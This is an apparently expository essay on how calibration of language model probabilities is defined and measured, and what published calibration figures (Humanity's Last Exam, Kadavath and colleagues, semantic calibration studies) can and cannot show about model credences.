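If the model multiplied the probability of every string in the leading class by about 0.64 and rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1, its confidence would fall to 60% and its loss to −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673. The paper proves that, for any grouping B, a model is perfectly confidence calibrated if and only if no such correction, with a factor that depends only on the confidence, would lower its average loss.

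The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that training finds all the improvements that are easy for the model to learn. The model produces one token at a time, so it must adjust the first token before the rest of the answer exists. The correction above is therefore easy only if the model has access to its confidence from the start. If the explanation is right, a base model should be semantically calibrated when it can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed over the classes.

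To test this, the researchers added a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to predict each model's own final answers to school mathematics problems, without intermediate reasoning. The models that learned to predict their own answers well also tended to be well calibrated. The models did worse at both when they normally reasoned step by step before answering.

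This result bears on the positive reason that Keeling and Street found missing. If the theory is right, calibrated answer shares are a sign that the network has information about its whole distribution of answers before it begins to write, and a mentalist would want to find an inner state of this kind. But the information concerns what the model will answer. The added weights could predict a wrong answer perfectly and still pass the test. The test also shows that the information is easy to extract, not that the model normally uses it. (These points about credences are inferences.)

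### The experiment

The main experiment in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from families including Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama. Some were base models and others were instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests). The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (difficult factual questions).

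Each prompt contained five worked examples, which showed the model whether to answer with a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning. The researchers used the reasoning style only for mathematics. They took up to 10,000 questions from each dataset, sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1, and grouped the answers. They measured calibration error with smooth ECE and ran more than 650 evaluations in total.

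As the theory predicted, only the base models that answered briefly or in a sentence were reliably calibrated. The errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show this pattern.

| Version and answer style | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, brief | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
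| Instruction-tuned, brief | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Instruction-tuned, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruction-tuned, reasoning | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 is possible only if a model gives nearly the same answer every time and is nearly always wrong. The format may partly explain such an extreme value, because Qwen models sometimes reasoned at length when the prompt called for a brief answer. The researchers discarded those responses, so the remaining ones may not be typical. The errors of about 0.5 for full sentences are harder to explain this way.

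Instruction-tuned models were usually overconfident, though not all further training had this effect. Of three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the base version and one trained on example responses were better calibrated than the third, which developers had also trained to prefer some responses to others. The loss for learning from examples rewards accurate probabilities, unlike the loss for learning preferences.

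Base models that reasoned first were instead underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common answer among their samples was almost always right, so in one sense we can attribute knowledge of the answer to these models. But that answer's share of the samples greatly understated how often it was right.

Size made no clear difference to the calibration of base models that answered without reasoning, although earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that larger base models were better calibrated. The findings are compatible because the earlier studies measured the probability of an option letter, while the newer result is based on the share of sampled answers with the same meaning.

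There is some noise in the confidences themselves. With 50 samples, a true share of 70% has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The test therefore assesses the shares in the samples, which only approximate the model's probabilities. (The calculation is a textbook one and does not appear in the paper.)

### Why do forecasts of text match the truth here?

The good results for base models may seem to refute Wagner and Abend, because the sampled shares come from token probabilities and nevertheless match how often the answers are right. But Wagner and Abend allow that the two can match if the text reports the facts faithfully. In this experiment, each prompt began with five questions and their correct answers. The most likely continuation of such a text is another correct answer, so forecasting the text and forecasting the truth become nearly the same task. (This explanation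 is an inference.)

The researchers' own caveat supports it. Their theory applies to questions that resemble the training text, and they would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. People often write false answers to such questions, so a base model could be badly calibrated about the facts even if it were perfectly calibrated about what people write.

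An argument by Hofweber and colleagues makes it harder to infer credences from semantic calibration. They argue that a belief is a state whose standard of correctness is truth, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. The standard for a base model's internal states is whether they help predict text, and even an accurate internal model of the world would be there only because it helped with that. They conclude that base models generally have no beliefs, but that models trained further for truthfulness might. Connecting a model to the world through a camera, or training it on text selected for being true, might also be enough for it to have beliefs.

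If Hofweber and colleagues are right, the most reliably calibrated models in the experiment are the ones without beliefs, and many of the models that may have beliefs are badly calibrated. Neither paper makes this comparison. Calibration would then be a poor sign of credences, at least when we measure it by sampled answers. One could instead reject the view that a state's origin in training determines whether it is a belief. Hofweber and colleagues concede that the line is unclear, since human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. An interpretationist, who attributes beliefs based on what a model does, would have little reason to accept the line.

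### Beyond the leading answer

The main result and the experiment in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* concern confidence calibration, so they support claims like "the model is 70% sure that its answer is right". An appendix extends the link with the training loss to full-distribution calibration. A model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no correction lowers the loss, where the correction may now depend on the whole vector π_x and treat each class differently. The researchers do not expect models to meet this condition, because there are too many such corrections for a model to learn them all from its training data. With many classes, even estimating the error would be infeasible. They think their explanation could cover some notions between confidence calibration and full-distribution calibration. They say the mathematics applies to one of these, top-label calibration,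 but the experiment did not test it.

With open questions, it is not even clear what the stronger notions would require. Top-label and classwise calibration need classes that recur, but "David Fincher" is the right answer to very few trivia questions. We could number the answers to each question by rank, so that class 1 is always the leading answer, but a test by rank can miss errors, as it did for the model with the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. (This argument is an inference from the definitions.)

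Although tokens recur, a general calibration test of the full distribution over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is infeasible because of the lower bound that Gopalan and colleagues proved. Pooled calibration is a feasible alternative, which compares the probabilities of all tokens at all positions with how often those tokens occur.

The average error on this test is tiny even for a model whose predictions are useless. At each position, the probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one token occurs, so the gaps between probabilities and outcomes total at most 2. Averaged over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is at most 0.00002. A pooled test of tokens is informative only if it gives more weight to likely tokens or reports different levels of probability separately.

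Good calibration of tokens also does not carry over to answers. Suppose that each answer is ten tokens long, and that the model always gives its leading token a probability of 0.8. On half of the questions, the leading token is always right. On the other half, it is right 60% of the time at each step, given that the earlier tokens were right. Every token is then confidence calibrated when we test it after the correct preceding text, since (1.0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. The probability of the whole answer is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, but the answer is right on about half of the questions. The token probabilities hide the difference between easy and hard questions, and multiplying them magnifies the error. (Both calculations are inferences from the definitions.)

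## What do the calibration figures published for language models test?

Most published calibration figures for language models measure confidence calibration. But researchers obtain the confidence in different ways, apply different standards for a right answer, and sort the answers into different bins.

In an early test, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave multiple-choice questions to four models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, and read off the probability of each option letter. In newer tests, the model often states its confidence instead. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected stated confidence on 2,500 expert-level questions, using a procedure borrowed from the trivia test SimpleQA. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) collected it for 398 proofs in theoretical computer science. *From Self-Confidence to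 Statistical Accuracy* (2026) measures the calibration of recent models, including Sonnet 5, on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images.

The table compares these figures with the semantic calibration results. The last column is an inference from the earlier matching of attributions to notions.

| Figure | Probability | Event | Notion | Bins and cases | Attribution it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
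| Kadavath and colleagues, charts | every option letter | that option is right | pooled | 10 equal-mass bins; BIG-Bench and four other datasets | none |
| Kadavath and colleagues, ECE | the top option letter | that option is right | confidence | 10 equal-mass bins; BIG-Bench | q sure that its answer is right |
| Kadavath and colleagues, option D | the letter D | option D is right | classwise, for one class | one chart; MMLU | q sure that D is right |
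| Phan and colleagues | a stated percentage | the answer matches the key | confidence | accounts of the bins differ; 2,500 questions | q sure that its answer is right |
| *TCSAlgBench* | a stated number | the verifier accepts the proof | confidence | bins of 40; 398 proofs | q sure that its proof is acceptable |
| *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* | the model's confidence | the output is right | confidence | eight runs of about 1,000 outputs | q sure that its answer is right |
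| *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* | share of 50 sampled answers | the leading answer is right | confidence | no bins; up to 10,000 questions per dataset | q sure that its leading answer is right |

None of these figures tests top-label or full-distribution calibration. Only the chart for option D tests classwise calibration, and only for one class. When a model gives a probability only for its top answer, as on Humanity's Last Exam, confidence calibration is the only one of Lane's three kinds that anyone can assess.

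### Errors that depend on the option

Kadavath and colleagues made their charts by sorting the probabilities of all options, right or wrong, into ten groups of equal size and plotting the average probability in each group against the share of options that were right. This tests pooled calibration. However, they computed the ECE from only the top option of each question, as other papers did, so their charts and their ECE test different notions of calibration.

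They note that the ECE would be smaller if it covered all the options. To see why, suppose a model always gives its four options 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, but the top option is right 55% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. The gap is 0.15 for the top option and 0.05 for each of the others. The average over all four is 0.075, half of the gap for the top option. (The example is an addition.)

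By this ECE, calibration nearly always improved with model size. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters. Kadavath and colleagues then replaced option D with "none of the above" in the questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, and charted calibration for D separately. It became much worse, because even the largest model gave "none of the above" too little probability. Showing that model 20 worked examples instead of five did not help.

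A pooled chart can completely hide a bias like this. Suppose a model gives 0.4 to one option and 0.2 to each of the other three, and each option gets the 0.4 in a quarter of the questions. The table shows how often each option is right.

| Option with 0.4 | A right | B right | C right | D right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
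| D | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

In this invented example, options given a probability of 0.4 are right 40% of the time on average, and options given 0.2 are right 20% of the time. The model therefore passes both the pooled test and the test of confidence calibration, even though its probability for D is always 0.15 too low. In Kadavath and colleagues' data, the ECE also rose when they added "none of the above", so the overall figure did reflect a problem, but only the chart for D showed where it was.

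In ordinary questions, D stands for a different proposition each time, so the chart for D mainly tests whether the model favours or avoids that position in the list. "None of the above" always means that no other option is right, so the second chart is a more meaningful classwise test. Its results count against reading the model's probability for that option as a well-calibrated credence, even though the model did well on the usual measure.

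Kadavath and colleagues also asked the models whether a proposed answer was true or false. They paired each BIG-Bench question with the correct answer and with one random wrong answer, so half of the proposed answers were true. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

This result depends on the mix of answers. Suppose that 70% of the proposed answers to which a model gives 0.7 are true, or seven for every three false ones. If the test included three wrong answers per question instead of one, and the model responded to them in the same way, there would be seven true answers for every nine false ones, and only 44% of the answers given 0.7 would be true. This is an inference from the test's design. The result supports attributing calibrated credences to the model on a balanced set of proposed answers, but not on every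 set.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is now a common source of calibration figures. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Each model writes an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. A second model compares the answer with the key and extracts the confidence. The calibration error is the root-mean-square version of ECE, in percentage points.

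The eight models in the original paper had calibration errors between 73 and 89 points and accuracies between 2.7% and 13.4%. By August 2025, the lowest error on Scale AI's leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, was 34 points. The current version, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, has 55 entries, with errors from 20 to 89 points. Its most accurate model answers 54.8% of the questions correctly and has an error of 39 points. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, identifies several of the other models as of May 2026.

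The last two columns of the next table are calculations from the published accuracy and error.

| Model | Accuracy | Published error | Highest possible average confidence | Error if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original paper | 2.7 | 89 | 92 | at most 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 | at most 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 | at most 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 | at most 5 |
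| Current entry with the lowest error | 46.5 | 20 | 67 | at most 5 |
| Current entry with the highest accuracy | 54.8 | 39 | 94 | at most 5 |

The last column gives the error we should expect from noise alone. Noise adds about p(1 − p)/n to the squared gap in a bin of n answers with confidence p, and over the whole test p(1 − p) averages at most a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy. With an accuracy of 54.8% and 25 bins of 100 answers, the expected error is therefore at most about

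sqrt(0.548 × 0.452 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 points, and with bins of 50 it would be 7. The published error is 39, so noise explains almost none of it. Even the lowest current error, 20, is far above the noise. With each model's individual confidences, one could obtain a more exact baseline by drawing new outcomes as if every stated confidence were correct and recomputing the error many times. This would be a special case of what Lane describes as consistency resampling.

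*TCSAlgBench* puts only 40 proofs in each bin, so a perfectly calibrated model that got half of its proofs accepted would have an error of about 8 points by chance. A difference of a few points between two models on this test is therefore weak evidence of which is better calibrated.

### Why the errors have fallen

The fourth column of the table uses the fact that a root-mean-square gap is never smaller than the average gap, so a model's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most the published error. GPT-4o's average confidence is therefore at most its 2.7% accuracy plus its 89-point error, or about 92%. For the most accurate current model, the maximum is 94%.

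Suppose a model states 94% for every answer. If it is right 2.7% of the time, its error is about 91 points. If it is right 54.8% of the time, its error is about 39, the figure on the leaderboard. The fall from the original errors to this one could thus be due entirely to better answers, without any change in the confidence that models state. Better accuracy does not explain every result, though. The entry with an error of 20 has almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which has an error of 51, and its average confidence must be much lower than 94%. (These are inferences from the published figures, which do not include the average confidence.)

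The selection of questions also affects the calibration errors. The organizers tried each question on several models before accepting it, and generally rejected it if a model answered correctly. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the organizers keep only the 200 questions it got wrong, its confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is 0%, so the selection alone produces a calibration error of 80 points.

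Four of the eight models in the original results had also been used to filter the questions. Their errors average 86, compared with about 81 for the other four, so selection against a particular model is at most a small part of the explanation. But the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so filtering with some models also disadvantages the others. Phan and colleagues argue that a model should recognize that such questions are beyond it. That is reasonable to expect of a model that has information about the kind of test it is taking, but the questions are still not representative of those people usually ask.

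Two details of the scoring can add to the error. If a response contains no confidence, the instructions for the second model are to record 100%. A model with an accuracy of 8% that omitted its confidence on a tenth of the questions, and was perfectly calibrated on the rest, would have an error of about 29 points. The answer key is also imperfect. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, even after a review process. If the key were wrong on 15% of the questions, a model that knew every answer and always stated 100% would have an error of about 15. Mistakes in the key matter more as the published errors approach 20. (Both calculations are additions.)

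A low calibration error would support saying that a model is, for example, "70% sure that its answer is right", at least on questions of this kind. It would not measure how good the answers are. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% has no calibration error, while one that is always right and always states 0% has an error of 100%. In the first case, the calibration error would fit a model that gives answers it is certain are wrong.

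### Different formulas under similar names

Scale Labs reports using the default settings of an earlier implementation of the root-mean-square error, but other papers describe that measure in incompatible ways. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 20 equal-width bins. *TCSAlgBench* follows Humanity's Last Exam and uses the released code with a bin size of 40. *AssertBench* (2025) sorts answers by confidence into bins of 50, and *AugMix* (2019), an image-classification paper, uses bins of 100.

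The choice affects even a model that always states its own accuracy as its confidence. With equal-width bins, all its answers fall into one bin and its error is exactly zero, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* notes. If the bins instead hold 100 answers each, the program has to split these identical confidences arbitrarily, and the accuracy will vary by chance from bin to bin. At an accuracy of 54.8%, the error would be about 5 points instead of zero. (The second case is an inference.)

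A root-mean-square calibration error is also not directly comparable with an ordinary ECE. If the root-mean-square error is R, the ECE (the average absolute gap) over the same bins lies between R² and R. A root-mean-square error of 0.39 is therefore compatible with an ECE from 0.15 to 0.39, and an error of 0.20 with an ECE from 0.04 to 0.20. A reader who saw "ECE 0.15" for one model and "calibration error 39%" for another could not tell which was better calibrated.

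Some scores are called "calibration" but measure something other than how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *GRACE* (2025) reveals clues to a question one at a time and records when a model answers, how confident it is, and whether it beats human players. It defines a perfectly calibrated model as one that always answers correctly, with full confidence, and before the humans. A model that states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time would fall short of this definition. The score may be a good measure of quiz play, but it cannot support a claim that the model has a credence of 0.6.

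### The Brier score and the log score

Since a model can have a low ECE without telling easy questions from hard ones, researchers often report other scores as well. The Brier score is the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The log score used here is the average of −ln p for right answers and −ln(1 − p) for wrong ones. Lower is better for both, and both reward honest probabilities.

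*AugMix* states how the Brier score is related to calibration. If r(p) is the share of answers with confidence p that are right, then

Brier score = average of (p − r(p))² + average of r(p)(1 − r(p))

The first part of the Brier score is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error. The second part is small if the confidences separate the answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A model can therefore improve its score by becoming better calibrated or by becoming more informative.

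The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidences. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random confidences score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose a model is right on 90% of the easy half of a test and on 10% of the hard half. The table shows the scores it would get for different pairs of confidences, with unlimited data. (The example is an addition.)

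| Confidence on easy and hard questions | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 and 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 1.32 | 0.9 |

The first two rows have the same ECE, although the confidences in the first are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The last three have the same AUROC, although only one of them is calibrated. The Brier and log scores are best for the confidences that are both calibrated and informative. They also rank the third row above the first, while ECE ranks the first above the third, because confidences of 0.6 and 0.4 are miscalibrated but still more useful than a constant 0.5.

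A model's Brier score is at least the square of its root-mean-square calibration error, so the errors published for Humanity's Last Exam also set a lower limit on that score. For GPT-4o the limit is 0.89², or about 0.79. If it had stated 2.7% for every answer, it would have scored 0.027 × 0.973, or about 0.03. For the most accurate current model the limit is 0.15, while a constant 54.8% would give 0.25, so we can't tell from the leaderboard whether this model's stated confidences are more or less useful than a constant number.

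The log score is harder to use with stated percentages. A single wrong answer at 100% makes it infinite, and the benchmark records 100% whenever a confidence is missing. Researchers would have to cap the percentages first, and the score would depend on the cap.

### Ranking without calibration

Kadavath and colleagues report both AUROC and the Brier score for P(IK), their term for the probability that the model knows the answer. They added an output to the 52-billion-parameter model and trained the model to predict, before answering, whether its answer would be right. They then compared a version trained only on trivia with one trained on four tasks.

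| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (missing words in stories) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |

The version trained on trivia had a higher AUROC on arithmetic than on trivia, but a worse Brier score. Its probabilities helped separate the arithmetic problems it could solve from those it couldn't, but they were not reliable as degrees of belief, which AUROC alone would not show. On LAMBADA its probabilities were uniformly low, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 0.5.

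The Brier scores have a complication of their own. P(IK) is meant to match the share of a model's sampled answers that are right, but for the score Kadavath and colleagues counted the outcome as 1 if more than half of the samples were right and as 0 otherwise. If 60% of the samples are right, a perfect prediction of 0.6 incurs a penalty of (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. Part of the score therefore reflects this rounding of the outcome instead of any fault in the prediction. (This is an inference from their definitions.)

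AUROC also does not detect a common effect of further training. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 similarly found that such training worsened calibration, a finding that *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* credits with helping to make calibration the standard measure. For a choice between "true" and "false", changing the temperature moves every probability towards or away from one half without changing their order, so the AUROC of P(True) would be the same before and after the correction, however large the calibration error had been.

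A good AUROC could still support a weaker attribution, that a model is more confident in one answer than in another. This comparison needs no number, so the scale of the probabilities does not matter. (No author cited here makes this argument.)

### Scores for all the options

The Brier score can also cover a whole vector of probabilities, as the squared distance between the vector and the outcome. This version includes every option, so it is sensitive to errors that a test of confidence calibration ignores, but it does not show those errors separately.

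The model whose outputs are the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 has an average vector Brier score of 0.54. A model with full-distribution calibration and the same outputs would also score 0.54. Replacing each output of the original model with the actual frequencies would lower its score to 0.52, and the difference of 0.02 is its calibration error in squared form. Someone who saw only the score of 0.54 would have no reason to suspect that every output was wrong. (The calculation is an addition.)

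## What can a well-calibrated model still lack?

A model can be perfectly calibrated without having any information about the questions it answers. Suppose the four options of every question on a multiple-choice test are shuffled at random, and a program gives each option a probability of 25% without reading the question. Each letter is right in a quarter of the questions, so the program's true calibration error is zero in all five senses: confidence, top-label, classwise, full-distribution and pooled.

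A well-calibrated model's probabilities may still be uninformative, meaning that they do not separate true answers from false ones. Suppose each question has four options, one of them correct. A program that gives every option 25% is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score over all the options is 0.75. A program that correctly rules out two options and, with no further clue, gives 50% to each of the others is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.5. A program that is always certain of the right answer is perfectly calibrated too, and its Brier score is 0.

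Someone who gets a four-option question in a language she can't read should be 25% sure of each option. But she would answer differently if the question were in her own language, whereas the program would still print 25% for each option. So the program's perfect calibration is no evidence that it has a credence about any question.

The result also depends on treating the letters as the classes. Suppose the options are the same four diseases in every question, in a random order, and disease D is the right answer 70% of the time. The program is still calibrated for the letters A to D. But it gives disease D a probability of 25% every time, so it fails a classwise test whose classes are the diseases. (This example and the others in this section are additions unless a source is named.)

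### Different cases behind one probability

A program can be calibrated and somewhat informative, yet give the same probability to cases that differ a great deal. The quiz program that gave "yes" 70% on every question was calibrated overall, although "yes" was right for 90% of the film questions and 50% of the chemistry questions. Grouping loss measures this kind of fault. Write π(X) for the share of cases with information X in which the event occurs, and r(p) for its share among all cases with forecast p. The Brier score then has three parts:

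Brier score = average of (p − r(p))² + average of (π(X) − r(p))² + average of π(X)(1 − π(X))

The first term is the squared calibration error, the second is the grouping loss, and the third is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. If X is the subject of the question, the quiz program's score of 0.21 is the sum of 0 for calibration, 0.04 for grouping and 0.17 for the remaining uncertainty.

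Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated the grouping loss of neural networks in 2023. We can estimate this loss by sorting cases with the same forecast into groups and comparing how often the event occurs in each. Differences within a group cancel out, as they do within the bins of ECE, so with unlimited data this method can understate the grouping loss but never overstate it.

The size of the grouping loss depends on what we include in X. If X is the full text of "Who directed *Fight Club*?", it determines the right answer, so π(X) is 0 or 1. Every uncertain credence about a settled fact would then have a grouping loss, which would only show that the model doesn't know everything. To judge a model's credences, it makes more sense to include only distinctions that the model draws. A grouping loss would then show that the model has information it does not use, which is the fault that Tang's second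 condition for justified credence is meant to detect.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns the same concern into a requirement. It applies to a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap:

P(Y = 1 | h(X) = q and X is in G) = q, for every q and every group G in the collection

The quiz program fails if the collection of groups includes film questions and chemistry questions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* considers an extreme case, the group of questions that a model answers wrongly. Only a model that gave all its wrong answers a confidence of zero could pass, so this group is unsuitable for testing calibration. A fair collection contains groups that someone could identify from the questions without the answer key.

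Even a multicalibrated model can still be uninformative. The program that always gives 25% is calibrated on the film questions, the chemistry questions and any other group, because the organizers shuffled the options in all of them. Small groups are also hard to test. If 1,000 questions cover 20 subjects and a perfectly calibrated model gives 0.7 on all of them, noise alone produces an average gap of about 0.05 per subject. Anyone who requires multicalibration also has to choose the groups, which brings back the reference-class problem.

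### Whose credences are the corrected numbers?

Engineers can often improve a classifier's calibration without teaching it anything about the questions. In temperature scaling, they choose the temperature T that gives the best log score on a set of questions with known answers, and use that T on new questions.

Suppose a model always gives its three options probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 in some order, and its top answer is right 70% of the time. Temperature scaling with T = 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The expected calibration error falls from 0.20 to almost zero. The order of the probabilities doesn't change, so every top answer stays the same and accuracy is still 70%.

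A single temperature can't correct errors that differ between answers. In Gupta and Ramdas's example, the program predicted both diseases with confidence 0.6, but it was right 20% of the time about one and 100% of the time about the other. If there are only these two diseases, any temperature changes both confidences to the same new value c. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are then c − 0.2 and 1 − c, which average 0.4 for any c. Recalibration can therefore produce excellent confidence calibration and still leave top-label calibration as bad as before.

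The corrected numbers may not be the model's credences, because they depend on the questions used for the correction. Two teams with different questions might choose T = 2 and T = 1.5, and it would be odd if the same network thereby acquired two different credences in one proposition. Another reason for doubt is that the correction uses an answer key that the network had no access to.

Counting only the numbers inside the network is too simple a test, because an engineer can divide the weights and biases of the network's last layer by T, and the network will then produce the corrected probabilities directly. Training also uses a kind of answer key, and nobody thinks that this alone makes the resulting probabilities someone else's rather than the network's.

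A better test is which number fits the model's behavior. Suppose a model's uncorrected probability is 90% and the corrected one is 70%, and we offer the model a bet that is worth taking only if the probability is above 80%. If it accepts this bet and others like it, it acts as if it were 90% sure, so it is overconfident, and the 70% is the corrector's estimate of how often such a model is right. If it declines bets that require more than 70% but accepts those that require less, the correction has converted its output into the probability it acts on, and 70% is the better measure of its credence.

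The answer can differ for a larger system. If hospital software treats patients according to the corrected probabilities, an interpretationist could attribute the corrected credences to the software as a whole, though not to the network alone. For a classifier that never makes a choice, there may be nothing to decide between the two numbers. (No author cited here makes this argument about recalibration.)

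### Where calibration fits among four criteria

A mentalist would look for a representation inside the model that functions as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for such a representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Researchers can look for one with a probe, a small separate model meant to recover what a language model believes from its internal activations.

Calibration is one part of accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein measure the accuracy of credences with a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, on questions that the model should be able to answer. Such a score also rewards informativeness, so the program that always gives 25% would do badly on easy questions despite its perfect calibration. They require accuracy instead of reasonable belief because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on much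 of the internet, and because true beliefs better explain why a model succeeds.

They mention calibration separately only for claims that nobody could settle, such as the one about the stars in the Milky Way. Dunn accepts that anyone who gives 50% to every claim and to its denial will be calibrated, so we can confirm calibration in that case without an answer key. If a model instead gave 90% to some of these claims and 10% to their denials, nobody could check whether about 90% of the claims it gave 90% were true.

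Accuracy on a test set is not enough to show that a probe tracks truth, because other properties can coincide with truth there. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined probes by Azaria and Mitchell that did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes were evidently tracking something other than truth.

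Coherence requires that the probabilities satisfy the probability axioms, stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and extend to logical combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Many properties besides truth have this structure, so coherence alone doesn't identify beliefs either. Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein treat it as a practical condition, since a representation that changed from topic to topic would reveal little about what a model believes on a new one. They cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction of "truth" in a model's activations could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

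Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by altering the activations. If they push the representation of a true statement towards "false" and the model then answers related questions worse, that is evidence that the model was using it. The test requires some idea of the model's goal, because true beliefs would also help a model whose goal is to deceive.

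An ordinary calibration test covers none of the last three criteria. Two of them are also easy to meet, as the program that always gives 25% shows. It is coherent if it also gives 75% to the denial of each option, and it is uniform across all subjects. But it is not accurate, and nothing inside it responds to a question.

### Do related probabilities fit together?

A calibrated model can also give incompatible probabilities to a claim and its denial. In this example, half the cases are of kind a and half are of kind b.

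| Cases | Claim is true | Probability of the claim | Probability of its denial | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| b | 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

A model can be perfectly calibrated on a claim and on its denial, yet give them probabilities that don't add up to 1. For example, it could give the claim 0.6 in every case, with the claim true in 60% of them. It could then give the denial 0.2 in a group of cases where the denial is true 20% of the time, and 0.6 in the remaining cases, where it is true 60% of the time. Both sets of probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but they add up to 0.8 in the first group and 1.2 in the second.

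The usual calibration test covers only one form of each question, so it cannot reveal when a model's probabilities for a claim and its denial fail to add up to 1. We would detect this conflict if we grouped cases by both probabilities together. In any group of cases, the frequencies of the claim and its denial add up to 1, so probabilities that match both frequencies must also add up to 1. Full-distribution calibration over all the related questions would therefore guarantee coherence.

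Li, He and Li (*Beyond Calibration*, 2026) looked for such conflicts in Jev, a commercial model that answers yes/no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text, and compared it with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels. For 100 items, the labels were entailment, neutral and contradiction, which describe how one sentence relates to another. The other 60 were questions about what a medical abstract concludes, given the abstract without its conclusion.

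The researchers asked ten questions about each item. For each of the three labels, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked which label was right. Across all items, the labels gave 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. For Qwen, the researchers obtained probabilities both from the first token of the answer and from a probability that the model stated.

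| Measure on the 480 pairs | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both probabilities above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev came closest to coherence on average, but it was not coherent. Variation between repeated requests would alone have produced an average distance from coherence of about 0.013. When asked about each of the three labels separately, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. These probabilities differed by an average of 0.091 from those it gave when asked which label applied.

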